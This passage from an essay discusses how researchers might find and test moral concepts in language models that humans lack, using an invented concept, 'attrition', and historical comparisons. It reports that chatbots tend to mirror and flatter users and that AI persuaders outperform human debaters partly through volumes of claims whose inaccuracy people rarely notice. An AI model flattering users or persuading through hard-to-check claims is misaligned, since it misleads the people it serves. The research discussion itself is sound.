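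Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, searched much more widely. They took 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from February 2025 in which the answer called for some judgment, and had a Claude model name the values that each answer showed, without giving it a fixed list. This produced 3,307 values, from helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, to rare ones such as filial piety. Every value in two standard lists, by the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Milton Rokeach, seemed to have an equivalent among them. Few of the human frameworks that the researchers examined had a place for values such as logical coherence, but people obviously have that concept.

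This method couldn't have found a moral concept that has no name, because it recorded every value as a short verbal label. A consideration that English has no phrase for would have received the nearest familiar label. To protect users' privacy, the researchers also dropped anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations, which would have excluded a rare concept.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) drew moral judgments from base models without human labels, using an algorithm that searches for answers consistent with one another. These judgments scored higher than those of the ordinary base models and chatbots on two collections of moral questions, Norm Bank and ETHICS. But both benchmarks are scored against human answers, so if a model had applied a moral distinction that people had missed, the resulting disagreements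 would have counted as errors.

### Adapting the chess method

The AlphaZero researchers could recognise a candidate concept without a name for it because they started from the program's choices and ended by teaching the concept. Researchers can try the same steps on moral cases, though each step is harder. The target in this example is attrition, an invented concept that means getting one's way by using up another person's patience.

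The chess search began with positions where a stronger version of AlphaZero disagreed with a weaker one. Nobody can rate two language models for moral strength, so researchers would have to begin with one model's verdicts. They could look for pairs of cases that score alike on the known moral terms but that the model judges differently. In one case, a man asks his sister for money once and she agrees. In the other, he asks every day until she agrees. Neither involves a lie, a threat or a theft, yet the model might accept the first and condemn the second. The researchers should drop close calls, as the chess search did, and also drop verdicts that change when someone rewords the case.

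In chess, one line of play supplied hundreds of comparisons, all presumably about the same plan, but a pair of moral cases supplies only one. Researchers can't simply pool pairs from different situations, because they would first need to know which pairs belong together. They could instead write a few hundred variants of a single pair, changing the people and the sums of money, and keep those where the verdicts still differ. But the variants would all share a topic, such as family quarrels about money, and whatever separates the cases in each pair may have to do with that topic.

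To find a direction that separates the pairs, let cᵢ be the activation for the condemned case in pair i and aᵢ the activation for the accepted one. The problem is then to

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v·cᵢ ≥ v·aᵢ + 1 for every pair i.

The most likely solution is a direction for badness in general. Liga and colleagues computed a single direction from pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence, and adding it to the activations also shifted moral judgments in all 14 models. Researchers could compute this general direction, g, separately and require v to be perpendicular to it (v·g = 0), but the readings along v and g could still be correlated. For example, if most activations lie near the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), readings along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) will rise and fall together. The researchers would therefore also have to compare the readings on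 real cases.

Searching the activations themselves would be safer than searching a dictionary of features, because a dictionary can rebuild each phrase fairly well and still lose the detail that makes it wrong. On the original pairs used by Liga and colleagues, the median dictionary explained only about 4 per cent of the difference between the two versions.

The novelty filter in chess compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. For moral concepts, the natural equivalent is to have people score each case on a long list of moral terms. If the scores predict the candidate's readings, the candidate is probably not new. "Pestering", for instance, covers the brother, but hardly the public office whose forms wear people down. However, such a list misses concepts that people already have but have no word for. In 1974, sexual harassment would have passed this filter as new, even though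 some of the women who went to court already had the concept. Language models, unlike AlphaZero, also learn from human writing, so any moral pattern in them is more likely to have come from people.

The next test is teachability, in which a second model studies prototypes of the candidate concept and then judges new cases. This pupil should have learned from different text and rarely agreed with the first model on these cases beforehand. Other pupils should study random cases, as in the chess work, to show how much of the improvement comes from extra training alone. A pupil that copies a model's moral verdicts is only becoming more like that model, whereas a chess pupil that copied AlphaZero's moves was usually also playing better.

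The grandmasters accepted AlphaZero as the better player and wanted to find its move, but most people shown the prototypes will have their own moral opinions and no reason to defer to a language model's. If the researchers ask whether a case is wrong, they will mostly learn what people already thought, so they should ask which cases belong together instead.

### An invented example

Another way to find a candidate is to look at what the known moral terms leave unexplained. Agrawal's work on whom a self-driving car should spare is a precedent. A simple model predicted 75.6 per cent of people's choices correctly, while a neural network predicted 76.8 per cent. Over four rounds, the researchers closed this gap by adding principles they could name to the simple model, such as a preference for saving humans over animals, so explaining the gap didn't require a concept that people couldn't express.

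In an example with invented numbers, researchers have people score 1,000 cases on 200 known moral terms, such as cruelty and deceit. From these scores they correctly predict 850 of a language model's verdicts. Adding one unlabelled feature raises the total to 900, because the feature corrects 70 predictions and spoils 20. The researchers fitted both predictors on other cases. An irrelevant feature would correct about as many predictions as it spoiled. Luck is not the main worry, because a search through 16,384 irrelevant features would produce a split as uneven as 70 to 20 only about once in 500 searches.

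The researchers first need to check the scores for the known terms. If the scores for cruelty are noisy, a feature that measures cruelty more accurately will improve the predictions without being anything new. Terms can also interact, as when deceit matters more because the victim is a child. The researchers therefore collect better scores and let the predictor combine them. Then they add the other explanations one at a time.

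| Added to the predictor, in turn | Correct without the feature | Correct with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known moral terms only | 850 | 900 | 50 |
| Better scores and combinations of terms | 861 | 902 | 41 |
| Topic | 868 | 903 | 35 |
| Wording, such as length and repeated words | 874 | 904 | 30 |
| Which verdict human raters would prefer | 879 | 905 | 26 |
| Legal risk, as assessed by lawyers | 886 | 906 | 20 |
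| Which verdict would please the user | 891 | 907 | 16 |
| Whether the case tends to trigger a refusal | 895 | 907 | 12 |

By the last row, about three-quarters of the gain has disappeared. The intermediate rows are a poor guide to how important each explanation is, because the steps would have different sizes if the researchers added the explanations in another order. The remaining gain of 12 cases might be the net result of 30 corrections and 18 spoiled predictions, and luck would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. With 10,000 cases and the same proportions, there would be 300 corrections and 180 spoiled predictions, which luck would almost never produce. A moral concept that affects one verdict in a hundred could be important, but researchers need many cases to detect it.

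Adjustments like these can also remove too much. Much of the law is based on morality, so a score for legal risk may contain part of the concept researchers are looking for. For example, once American courts accepted sexual harassment as discrimination, legal risk alone would have predicted many of the verdicts that depend on the concept of sexual harassment. Researchers can write cases specifically to separate explanations that usually occur together.

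### Separating the explanations

Suppose the texts that most strongly activate the feature in the example are mostly complaints about call centres. If the feature only tracks that topic, it should respond as strongly to a company that cancels contracts on the first call as to one that demands four calls. If it tracks attrition, it should distinguish between the two companies. It should also make the same distinction in families and public offices, even if the researchers chose it using only examples about call centres.

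Stories of attrition tend to contain words such as "again" and "finally". To check whether a feature is responding only to these words, researchers can remove them, translate the story, or use the same words in a harmless story about a woman who calls her mother again and finally gets through. They should also vary the question that follows the case, since the word "morally" can activate a feature by itself. Liga and colleagues found some features that distinguished moral pairs from pairs about other norms. A few of these features responded to abstract ideas such as injustice, some to words such as "stealing" and "torture", and many to punctuation and function words.

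Rater habits are harder to spot because they can look like moral opinions. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and these ratings contain some odd preferences. Peng and colleagues, in their defence of sparse autoencoders as tools for discovery, describe feedback data in which raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to mark down those that emphasised environmental sustainability. Raters might also sympathise with people who complain at length. The obvious check is to look for the feature in the base model, which hasn't been trained on the ratings. If it appears only in the chat model, the ratings are the most likely cause, though later training can also sharpen a distinction that the base model already made. Yu and colleagues found directions that pointed the wrong way at 33 per cent of layers in the base version of one Llama model, compared with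 4 per cent in the chat version.

Legal risk affects moral verdicts even when nobody asks about the law. To predict people's choices well, Agrawal had to include a separate penalty for pedestrians crossing illegally. A model might condemn the four phone calls because consumer law often forbids such tricks. Researchers could test this by setting the same story in a country that allows the practice and in one that bans it. They could also rely more on cases like the brother's, which the law mostly ignores.

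Flattery is a particular danger with attrition because most people who tell a chatbot about it will be the ones subjected to it. Huang and colleagues found that Claude mostly supported its users and often mirrored their values, for example by emphasising authenticity when they did. A feature that seems to track attrition might therefore only track whomever the user is annoyed with. If so, its response should change when the brother tells the story and asks whether his sister is being unreasonable, whereas a feature that tracks attrition should still respond to his conduct.

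A trained-in refusal can look like a moral judgment too. In the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, Claude strongly resisted the user only 3.0 per cent of the time, typically when a request was likely to break Anthropic's usage policy. Some stories of attrition resemble harassment, and a model may have learned to avoid that subject regardless of the plot. Researchers can test for this by including sensitive questions that involve no wrongdoing, such as how to recognise the symptoms of poisoning, and by asking for a choice between options A and B instead of a verdict. When Liga and colleagues used such choices, the heads that had mattered for ordinary verdicts clearly mattered in only about half of the models. Researchers should therefore require a feature that predicts verdicts in one format to predict them in another.

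Two further checks would fill gaps in the existing studies. The first is for emotional charge, because moral cases are usually upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the component shared by the six moral directions might be emotional charge, but did not run a control to test this. For attrition, a suitable control would be a long illness that wears someone down with nobody to blame. The second check uses cases of imprudence and bad manners, since a feature can affect every kind of verdict on conduct without being specifically moral.

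Selection can make even a general feature look moral. If researchers test hundreds of features and keep those that do best on moral cases, the selected features will tend to favour moral cases. Liga and colleagues correct for this by choosing components in the same way on pairs about other norms and measuring how strongly those components favour their own category. With "morally" in the prompt, heads chosen on half of the moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on the remaining moral pairs as on the others. Heads chosen on other norms favoured their own category by a factor of 1.01, so hardly any moral preference remained after the correction.

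### A controlled test with people

A feature that passes all these checks might still be familiar to people, or impossible for them to learn. The study with four grandmasters had no comparison group, so a better experiment would teach different things to different groups and then give everyone the same test.

One group of 100 people would study 40 prototypes of attrition, each next to a similar case that doesn't involve it. Another 100 would spend the same time on 40 prototypes of an unrelated feature from the same model. A third group would read the best ordinary-language description of attrition anyone could write. The examples would not contain the word "attrition", and nobody would be told the model's verdicts on the cases.

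Each question in the test would show one example of a feature and ask which of two new cases belongs with it. Everyone would answer 40 questions about each feature before the lesson and 40 different ones afterwards, without feedback. The two new cases should match in topic and length. A separate panel should have rated them equally wrong, because otherwise people could succeed by always choosing the worse behaviour. Some of the later questions should come from areas the lesson didn't cover, such as negotiations between countries, and the researchers should repeat the test a week later.

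If each of the first two groups improves more on the feature it studied, the gain isn't just from familiarity with the test or the model. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The difference between two groups of 100 then has a standard error of 10 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 1.4 points, so a real advantage of 5 points should be easy to detect. With four people in each group, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the same advantage would be hard to distinguish from chance.

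If the group given the written description does as well as the group that studied examples, people lacked only a word for the concept. I expect that result for attrition. A concept would be a stronger candidate for being machine-only if several writers studied the prototypes and none of their descriptions helped, but the examples did.

High scores before the lesson would suggest that people already had the concept, so the choice of participants matters. Some people know far more than others about a particular wrong, and debt advisers, social workers and people who have abandoned a claim for benefits might sort the cases of attrition correctly at the first attempt. Researchers who recruited only students could miss this and wrongly conclude that the concept was new to humans.

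The lesson should use fixed examples, at least at first. The conversations that Kim and colleagues favour are hard to compare, since even experts from the same school who work on the same project may prefer different explanations. If fixed examples fail, a conversation might still succeed, so the failure would be evidence only against teaching with fixed examples.

After the sorting test, the researchers could ask participants how wrong each case is. Some might identify attrition perfectly and see nothing wrong with it, though McDowell would expect them to do badly on unfamiliar cases. The researchers could test this by comparing them with people who had come to object to attrition.

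A teaching test compares people's answers with the model's own grouping, so even a clear success would show only that people can learn that grouping. They could learn a prejudice as easily as a moral insight. Agrawal found that people choosing whether to save a human or a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other humans. Students could easily learn this pattern from examples and predict the choices in new dilemmas, but their success would be no reason to value criminals' lives less.

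## How could a candidate moral concept be tested before people act on it?

Even if people can learn a candidate concept, it needs more tests before anyone changes a law or blames a neighbour because of it. Morality has no clear measure of success like winning at chess, and every alternative test can give the wrong answer. Researchers could compare the tests by trying them on past moral concepts, only some of which deserved acceptance.

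### Fit with considered judgments

An obvious first test is to compare the concept with what people already believe about right and wrong, provided they formed those beliefs under decent conditions. John Rawls called such beliefs considered judgments. He excluded judgments people make with little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who was called at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which patient would receive a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others, so his choice was hardly a considered judgment.

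Norman Daniels argued in 1979 that people should also test their judgments and principles against background theories, such as theories of what a person is or how societies work. He called the result wide reflective equilibrium. The background theories need some independent support, or they would only repeat the judgments they are meant to test. To test the invented concept of attrition, people would add it to their beliefs and see what else had to change. They might find that they now object to a charity's nine polite reminders, and would have to decide whether the objection is an insight or a reason to drop the concept.

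Richard Brandt objected to the method because making beliefs consistent doesn't make them credible if they weren't credible before, so a consistent set of prejudices would pass. Daniels replied that no judgment is safe from revision in a wide equilibrium, because the background theories draw on evidence from elsewhere. For example, someone who thinks women unfit for a job may have to give up that belief after learning how women in the job perform. This reply works well for prejudices that depend on factual mistakes, but less well for other prejudices.

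Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest using AI to predict what people would judge if they were not ignorant, confused or biased. They point out that people already criticise one another for these faults, so the corrections would apply people's own standards. One of their examples is Justice Thurgood Marshall's argument that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. But lacking a concept is different from being ignorant of the facts, confused or biased. The judges who dismissed the first sexual harassment claims had the facts of each case, and even an unbiased judge might have seen only a personal quarrel.

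### Recognition by the people concerned

The people a concept concerns often know things that nobody else does. The women in Farley's class knew why they had left their jobs, while their employers may have recorded only "personal reasons". If people who had abandoned a benefit claim heard a description of attrition and said it had happened to them, that would be some evidence that the grouping matches a real wrong.

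People can also recognise themselves in a false description. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many American patients came to believe, often during therapy, that satanic cults had abused them as children, but investigators found no evidence of the organised cults they described. People can make the opposite mistake too, when they get used to bad treatment and stop seeing it as a wrong. Infants and animals can't be asked whether a description fits their experience.

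Researchers can guard against suggestion by collecting people's own stories before checking whether the concept fits them, roughly as happened in Farley's class. People who have got used to a wrong may not recognise a concept that describes it, and there is no equally good remedy for this. A failure to recognise a concept should therefore count against it without being decisive.

### Consistent use by independent people

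If two people who learned a concept separately can't agree on which cases it covers, nobody could follow a rule based on it or know when they had broken it. Researchers can measure agreement by giving both people the same new cases and correcting for chance matches. Suppose each person labels 30 of 100 complaints as attrition, and their answers match on 84. If each had picked 30 complaints at random, their answers would match on about 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58 per cent. The usual corrected score, Cohen's kappa, is (0.84 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

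Good moral concepts often do worse on this test than silly concepts do. People often disagree about what is fair, but they can easily agree on someone's star sign if they know the person's birthday. A defender of the test can reply that it sets only a minimum. People who disagree about fairness in borderline cases still agree in many others, such as when a judge takes a bribe, and a concept that produced no such agreement would be useless however deep it was.

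### An explanation that people can check

A model's verdict that attrition (wearing someone down until they agree) is wrong gives people a reason to accept it only if they already trust the model. An explanation might give other people a reason too. Someone could argue that a person who is worn down hasn't changed their mind, so their agreement doesn't justify what the other person does next. Anyone can assess that argument, whether a person or a model thought of it. Researchers can also check what it implies, for instance that customers who give up trying to cancel on the third call still want to cancel a month later.

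Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that a system that forms its own categories might predict very accurately which acts people will condemn and still be unable to give reasons that people would recognise as reasons. The opposite danger is a language model that can write a plausible defence of anything. McDowell's followers would add that a thick concept may have no explanation that makes sense to people who don't share the concern behind it.

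People can explain to a child why teasing is cruel without being able to define cruelty, so an explanation doesn't have to be a definition. To guard against rationalisation, people who haven't seen the model's own account could write the explanation, and others could use it to predict which new cases fall under the concept. If the predictions fail, the explanation was probably invented after the fact.

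### Agreement between separately trained systems

Biologists have more reason to trust a protein feature if it appears in several models, and the same check would remove moral candidates that are accidents of one training run. It would do little to remove shared prejudices, because nearly all large language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and an attitude common in the writing will be common in the models. Agreement between models would be more informative if developers trained them on text from different languages and periods, and used different raters or none. For example, if one system had learned attrition from complaints to American companies, finding the same concept in a system trained on nineteenth-century Russian letters would be much stronger evidence than finding it in another system trained on similar complaints.

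### Tracing the concept to its training

A debunking argument is an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. If a model labels attrition as wrong only because its raters disliked call centres, people have no reason to take that label seriously. Developers could look for such a source by retraining the model without the ratings, or without a certain class of documents, and checking whether the concept disappears.

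Tracing a candidate moral concept to an unflattering origin doesn't show that it is mistaken, because true beliefs have causes too. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has shaped people's moral attitudes so strongly that moral realists struggle to explain why those attitudes should match independent moral truths. If origins like that discredit a belief, they may discredit most of human morality along with the machine's concept.

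A better question is whether the same causes would have produced the concept even if nothing wrong had happened. Dislike of call centres might well have produced it anyway. But if the concept comes from thousands of letters by people who gave up something they were entitled to, it exists partly because of their loss, so tracing it to those letters makes it more credible.

### Two historical cases

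In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, claimed to have identified a disease that made enslaved people run away. He named it drapetomania, from the Greek for "runaway" and "madness". He taught that slaves would rarely run away if masters provided for them but kept them submissive, and he recommended whipping those who became sulky without cause. *De Bow's Review*, a leading Southern magazine, reprinted his report. Cartwright presented drapetomania as a medical diagnosis, but it was also a thick moral concept, because it both described running away and condemned it as a defect. This implied that the person had no good reason to leave.

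"Sexual harassment" is a useful comparison because it was also a new name that changed how people judged familiar behaviour. The table shows the result of each test, based on what people could have known at the time.

| Test | Sexual harassment, mid-1970s | Drapetomania, 1851 | Would it have told them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered judgments | Five of six trial courts rejected the claims, and the comparison with race later helped | Fitted what most slaveholders believed | Only with wide reflection, by people outside the powerful group |
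| Recognition | Women came to a public meeting with cases of their own | Fugitives had published quite different reasons for leaving | Yes |
| Consistent use | Easy for sexual demands, harder for jokes and remarks | Very easy, since anyone could see who had run away | No, it favours drapetomania |
| Explanation | A supervisor's power over pay and jobs, which anyone could check | Assumed that the enslaved had no good reason to leave | Yes |
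| Separate systems | Models trained on the public record might all have missed it | Models trained on slaveholders' writing might all have found it | No |
| Debunking | Women left their jobs because of how men behaved | Slaveholders would have welcomed it whether or not it was true | Yes |

Consistent use gives the worst result as a test because it favors drapetomania, the supposed disease that made enslaved people run away, over sexual harassment. Running away is far easier to identify than a hostile working environment. A machine rewarded for clean, predictable groupings could likewise find something like drapetomania more easily than something like sexual harassment.

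The answers for separate systems are guesses because no such systems existed, but doctors are a rough human equivalent. Physicians who had trained and worked among slaveholders might well have agreed with Cartwright, and their agreement would have been little evidence that he was right.

Testing the concept by what it explained worked well here, even without hindsight. Cartwright himself listed cruel treatment, an ordinary reason to leave, among the causes of flight. A few years later, Frederick Law Olmsted, a Northern journalist, noted that white indentured servants had often run away too, and mockingly suggested that the disease must have come from Europe. If no disease was needed to explain why these servants ran away, the same was true of slaves.

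Asking people whether they recognize their own experience in a concept would have exposed drapetomania, the supposed illness that made enslaved people flee, only if somebody had asked the right people. Frederick Douglass had published an account of his life in slavery in 1845, and anyone who read it could see why he escaped. But Southern courts generally barred Black people from testifying against white people, and a panel chosen by slaveholders would not have included Douglass. Debunking a concept by pointing to the interests behind it also depends on who judges. Women who wanted better treatment at work stood to benefit from the concept of sexual harassment, just as slaveholders stood to benefit from drapetomania. The two cases differ in whether the evidence depended on the interest, and an employer in 1975 might have insisted that the evidence for sexual harassment did.

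Two cases with known outcomes are an easy check on these tests. With a real candidate, nobody would yet know the outcome, and the people running the tests would have blind spots too. It would make sense to give the most weight to the recognition, explanation and debunking tests, and to let people with no stake in the model choose who takes part.

### Should people take a machine's word for it?

All these tests take time, and people might be tempted to skip them if the machine had often been right. They would then be relying on moral deference, which means accepting a moral view because somebody else holds it. Most people will take a doctor's word about a drug but are uneasy taking anyone's word that an act is wrong.

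Alison Hills defended that unease in 2009 with the case of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. Eleanor realises that it raises moral questions, but she asks a reliable friend instead of thinking about them herself, and the friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this, but says she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to reach the right conclusion about a similar but different case. Without that understanding, she can't justify herself to others, and if she does the right thing, she doesn't do it for the reasons that make it right.

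Karen Jones had earlier described Peter, who lives in a housing cooperative whose members interview people who want to move in. The women sometimes object that a male applicant is sexist, and Peter often can't see it. He has good evidence that they notice things he misses, so he should defer to them until his perception improves. A well-meaning judge in 1975 was in a similar position and could have deferred to women about harassment before fully understanding it.

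David Enoch defended deference in 2014 by appealing to risk. Suppose a person would get 7 in 10 hard decisions right, and a friend would get 9 in 10 right. If the person refuses to follow the friend, the person wrongs others in two more of every ten decisions. It seems self-indulgent to impose that risk on other people for the sake of one's own understanding.

Hills is right that Eleanor is missing something valuable, but Enoch is also right that other people shouldn't suffer for her efforts to acquire it. A person can respect both points by deferring now and trying to understand later, as Peter does. For machines, the harder problem is establishing the 9 in 10 figure. Peter can check the women's judgment against what he later comes to see for himself. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that moral experts are hard to identify because nobody can check their answers independently, the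 way people check a forecast against the next day's weather. The reliability of a machine with an unfamiliar concept is even harder to establish than a human expert's, because people can't yet check its most important judgments.

Enoch has also suggested a more cautious role for AI, in which it generates moral hypotheses and humans judge them. This is consistent with his defence of deference, which applies only to an adviser known to be reliable, because a hypothesis can be worth considering whatever its source. This role also suits the most promising route to a new moral concept, in which a machine groups the cases and people supply the concern.

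The test's weakness is that its human judges may share the blind spot that kept the concept hidden. Most federal judges who heard the first harassment cases would have rejected the hypothesis. The outcome also depends on which hypotheses the machine produces and how it words them. Using several panels, including people the concept concerns, would reduce both problems. If developers also kept the rejected hypotheses, a later panel could reconsider them.

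### A concept that passes but nobody can grasp

A concept that no human can grasp couldn't pass all six tests if they were applied strictly. People would have to understand it, at least in part, before they could fit it into their beliefs, apply it independently or assess an explanation of it. It could pass only weaker versions of those tests. For example, a model might predict that people would accept the concept if they could think for a thousand years. People might also recognise the wrong in each flagged case without knowing what the cases had in common.

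Suppose a system flags 200 decisions by a city's housing office. Investigators review these and 200 decisions chosen at random, without knowing which were flagged. They find an ordinary wrong, such as a broken promise, in 120 of the flagged decisions and 30 of the random ones. The flag is useful for finding wrongs. It also gives the office some reason to look harder at the other 80 flagged decisions, though these may be false alarms.

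The office could reasonably delay an eviction while someone reviewed it, since the delay does little harm and the office can reverse it. Punishing an official for one of the 80 would be much harder to defend. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that when people's lives are at stake in law, war or medicine, they deserve to know why an AI system decided against them. The official could not learn what to do differently next time, because nobody could say what had been wrong.

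If a system with an excellent record warned that a new policy was a moral catastrophe, Enoch's argument from risk would support holding back, even if nobody understood the warning. Hills could agree to the delay but add that the people who held back would not understand why they were right to. But the same argument would apply to a system that only seemed to have an excellent record, and people cannot dispute a warning they do not understand.

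### Agreement after a conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to rely on a simpler test, which is to let people discuss the concept with the model and see whether they end up agreeing. In the paper's main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and had prepared for about eight hours each.

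The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups who talked to human persuaders. A separate experiment tested the effect on behaviour by letting people give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

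Agreement is evidence for a moral concept only if people would be less likely to agree with a bad one. Suppose a model can persuade 48 per cent of opponents to accept a good concept and 40 per cent to accept a bad one. Learning that a particular opponent was persuaded should then multiply the odds that the concept is good by 48/40, or 1.2. Someone who gave the concept a 50 per cent chance of being good should raise that only to about 55 per cent.

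The way the models persuaded people makes this more worrying. Their messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a persuader was being inaccurate, since the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

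The people in these experiments may not have been misled, since some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and may have taught people a good deal. The experiments were also about public policies, and nobody knows whether a new moral concept would be easier or harder to argue for. But someone who has just changed their mind can't easily tell whether they learned something or were only out-argued.

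A better test would randomly assign some people to a model that argues for attrition, and others to the same model arguing for a sham concept that experts designed to be worthless. Only the difference between the groups would count. The researchers could also limit the model to messages of human length and speed, since an AI under those limits did no better than the debaters did after coaching. They should also wait before asking people what they think of the concept. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Waiting would filter out much of the temporary agreement, but also some real learning.

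### Models as judges

Human panels are slow, so developers may be tempted to have language models judge the candidates. The closest evidence comes from AI safety research, another field where there is often no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, where guessing would score 50. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on 77 per cent.

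Fable 5's score of 60 per cent is barely above chance. With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard error of about 5 points, so the score is just under two standard errors above 50 per cent. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60 per cent roughly two times in five. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it improved by the same amount in a harder version of the test. But Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so strength on those tests evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment of research proposals.

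The human figure of 77 per cent also needs care. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. Baig and colleagues compared their preferences with those of researchers who had taken part in a different discussion. Across all the judgments, the researchers barely agreed with each other, with agreement at 53 per cent before discussion and 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose only among judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident, from 59 to 68 per cent. The 77 per cent figure counts only those confident judgments, and only pairs of proposals that the researcher scored at least two points apart out of five.

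A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither side had enough time for a considered opinion. The schedule gave the researchers about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models used little text and couldn't search the web. More time might well raise both scores, but it would be less likely to fix the models' sensitivity to order. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

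Models do much better on tasks scored by results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models chose experiments to solve fixed research problems in AI. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts with less than half the computing power. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

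How far these results apply to ethics depends on the task. Language models already predict fairly well whether people will condemn a familiar kind of act, and a poor score on research proposals is no reason to doubt that. Judging whether people should adopt an unfamiliar moral concept is more like choosing a good question, and the results there are discouraging. Ethics is probably the harder case because no experiment will show whether attrition is wrong, whereas a safety proposal may eventually succeed or fail in practice.

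A higher score wouldn't settle the matter either, because the benchmark measures agreement with experts. If a similar test had been built from the opinions of federal trial judges in the mid-1970s, a model with a perfect score would have rejected the concept of sexual harassment in five cases out of six. Models could still help with the earlier tests, such as by finding cases where two users of a concept disagree or looking for the concept's source in the training data, because people can check that work themselves.
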